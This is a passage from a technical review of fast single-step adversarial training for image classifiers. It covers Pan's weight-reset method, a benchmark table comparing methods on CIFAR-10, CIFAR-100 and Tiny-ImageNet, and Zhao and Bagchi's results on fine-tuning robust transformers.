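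The reset works only if the average stays robust. Pan therefore combined it with a training loss that consists of the cross-entropy on clean images plus two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked class scores. On CIFAR-10 this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over four random seeds, and no run collapsed. Without the reset, two of the four runs collapsed and ended near 7.5%.

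Those totals overstate the evidence for the reset, because only one of the four protected runs used it. Another seed collapsed without the protection and survived with it, although no reset took place. In the unprotected run with that seed, accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59%, so the rule would not have triggered a reset there either. Pan notes that extra measurements during training alter the random numbers and can change which seeds collapse.

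Controlled comparisons on the run that did need a reset are more convincing. With a threshold of 8 points, it finished at 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, training was identical up to the collapse, but the reset came one epoch later. The average had already deteriorated by then, and the run finished at 7.9%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without any detection, gave 50.0%. Pan also calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53% after four runs without a collapse.

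In plain gradient-sign training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too, the reset gave only 38.3%, about what the benchmark's averaged weights achieve without it. A reset can return a network to weights at which the sign step is still accurate, but something else has to keep it there, and Pan's method uses penalties for this.

### The methods under one protocol

The table gives results from Pan and Yao's benchmark for a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs at 8/255. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations stored in earlier epochs, NuAT penalises differences between clean and attacked scores across a whole batch, and LIET removes label information during training. The weight-reset row comes from Pan's later paper, which follows the same protocol.

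| Training method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient-sign | 69.2% | 37.3% | 16.6% | 33 |
| Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 32 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.9% | 45.9% | 25.0% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 25.4% | 94 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 26.3% | 44 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 14.4% | 49 |
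| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 26.6% | 43 |
| Penalties with weight reset | 79.7% | 50.5% | 27.2% | 63 |
| Multi-step | 85.4% | 44.3% | 21.4% | 116 |
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 117 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training, but this depends on which multi-step row one compares them with. The last row is the fairer comparison because the single-step methods also use averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, LIET, which Pan helped to develop, comes within half a point of that row and takes 37% as long.

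N-FGSM and GradAlign are about equally robust here, although GradAlign takes nearly three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took ten hours, longer than multi-step training, and reached 17.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM reached 18.8% in a little over two hours. At this budget, GradAlign's direct penalty on curvature seems to add little robustness beyond what N-FGSM's noise achieves in less time. GradAlign's advantage should be greater at larger budgets, which the benchmark does not test.

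NuAT shows that success on one dataset can be a poor predictor of success on another. The weight reset has a related weakness, because Pan had to change the strengths of the two penalties for each dataset. No reset occurred in the final runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so those scores reflect only the penalties.

The benchmark is also weak evidence of whether a method prevents collapse. Pan and Yao kept the most robust version from each run, so a method can collapse late in training and still score well, as Mehouachi and Jabari's method did on CIFAR-100.

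### Fine-tuning a robust network

These remedies may be unnecessary when training starts from a network that is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned two transformers, which other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, on five smaller datasets. Plain gradient-sign fine-tuning never collapsed at 4/255 or 8/255, but a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to a multi-step attack.

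Training fewer of the weights increased stability. The table gives the largest budget at which fine-tuning on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, stayed stable.

| Weights trained | Largest stable budget |
|---|---|
| All | 8/255 |
| Small added layers and the final layer | 12/255 |
| Added constants (biases) and the final layer | 16/255 |
| Final layer only | 32/255, the largest tested |

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights limits how far the network's features can change. This fits the earlier evidence on collapse. If only the final layer changes, training cannot create a new filter that amplifies noise, so the features keep whatever smoothness they had at the start.

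Averaged over the datasets, a Swin Transformer fine-tuned with the gradient-sign method was 0.39 points less accurate under a ten-step attack at 4/255 than the same model fine-tuned with the seven-step method, and 1.39 points less accurate at 8/255. Gradient-sign fine-tuning took a quarter of the time and gave slightly higher clean accuracy. On the two datasets tested with AutoAttack, the average gap was at most half a point, so gradient masking does not explain the result. Random starts and GradAlign did not improve robustness on Caltech256, and GradAlign took about 50% longer.

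Even when training remains stable, a weak attack can leave the network less robust. With perturbations of up to 32/255, training only the final layer with the gradient-sign attack gave about half the robust accuracy of the seven-step version, although neither run collapsed. The compute saving also applies only to fine-tuning, and the adversarial pretraining that comes first takes compute of its own. Comparing training from scratch with fine-tuning does not show how much of the stability comes from the robust starting weights, because the network trained from scratch was a ResNet and the fine-tuned ones were transformers.
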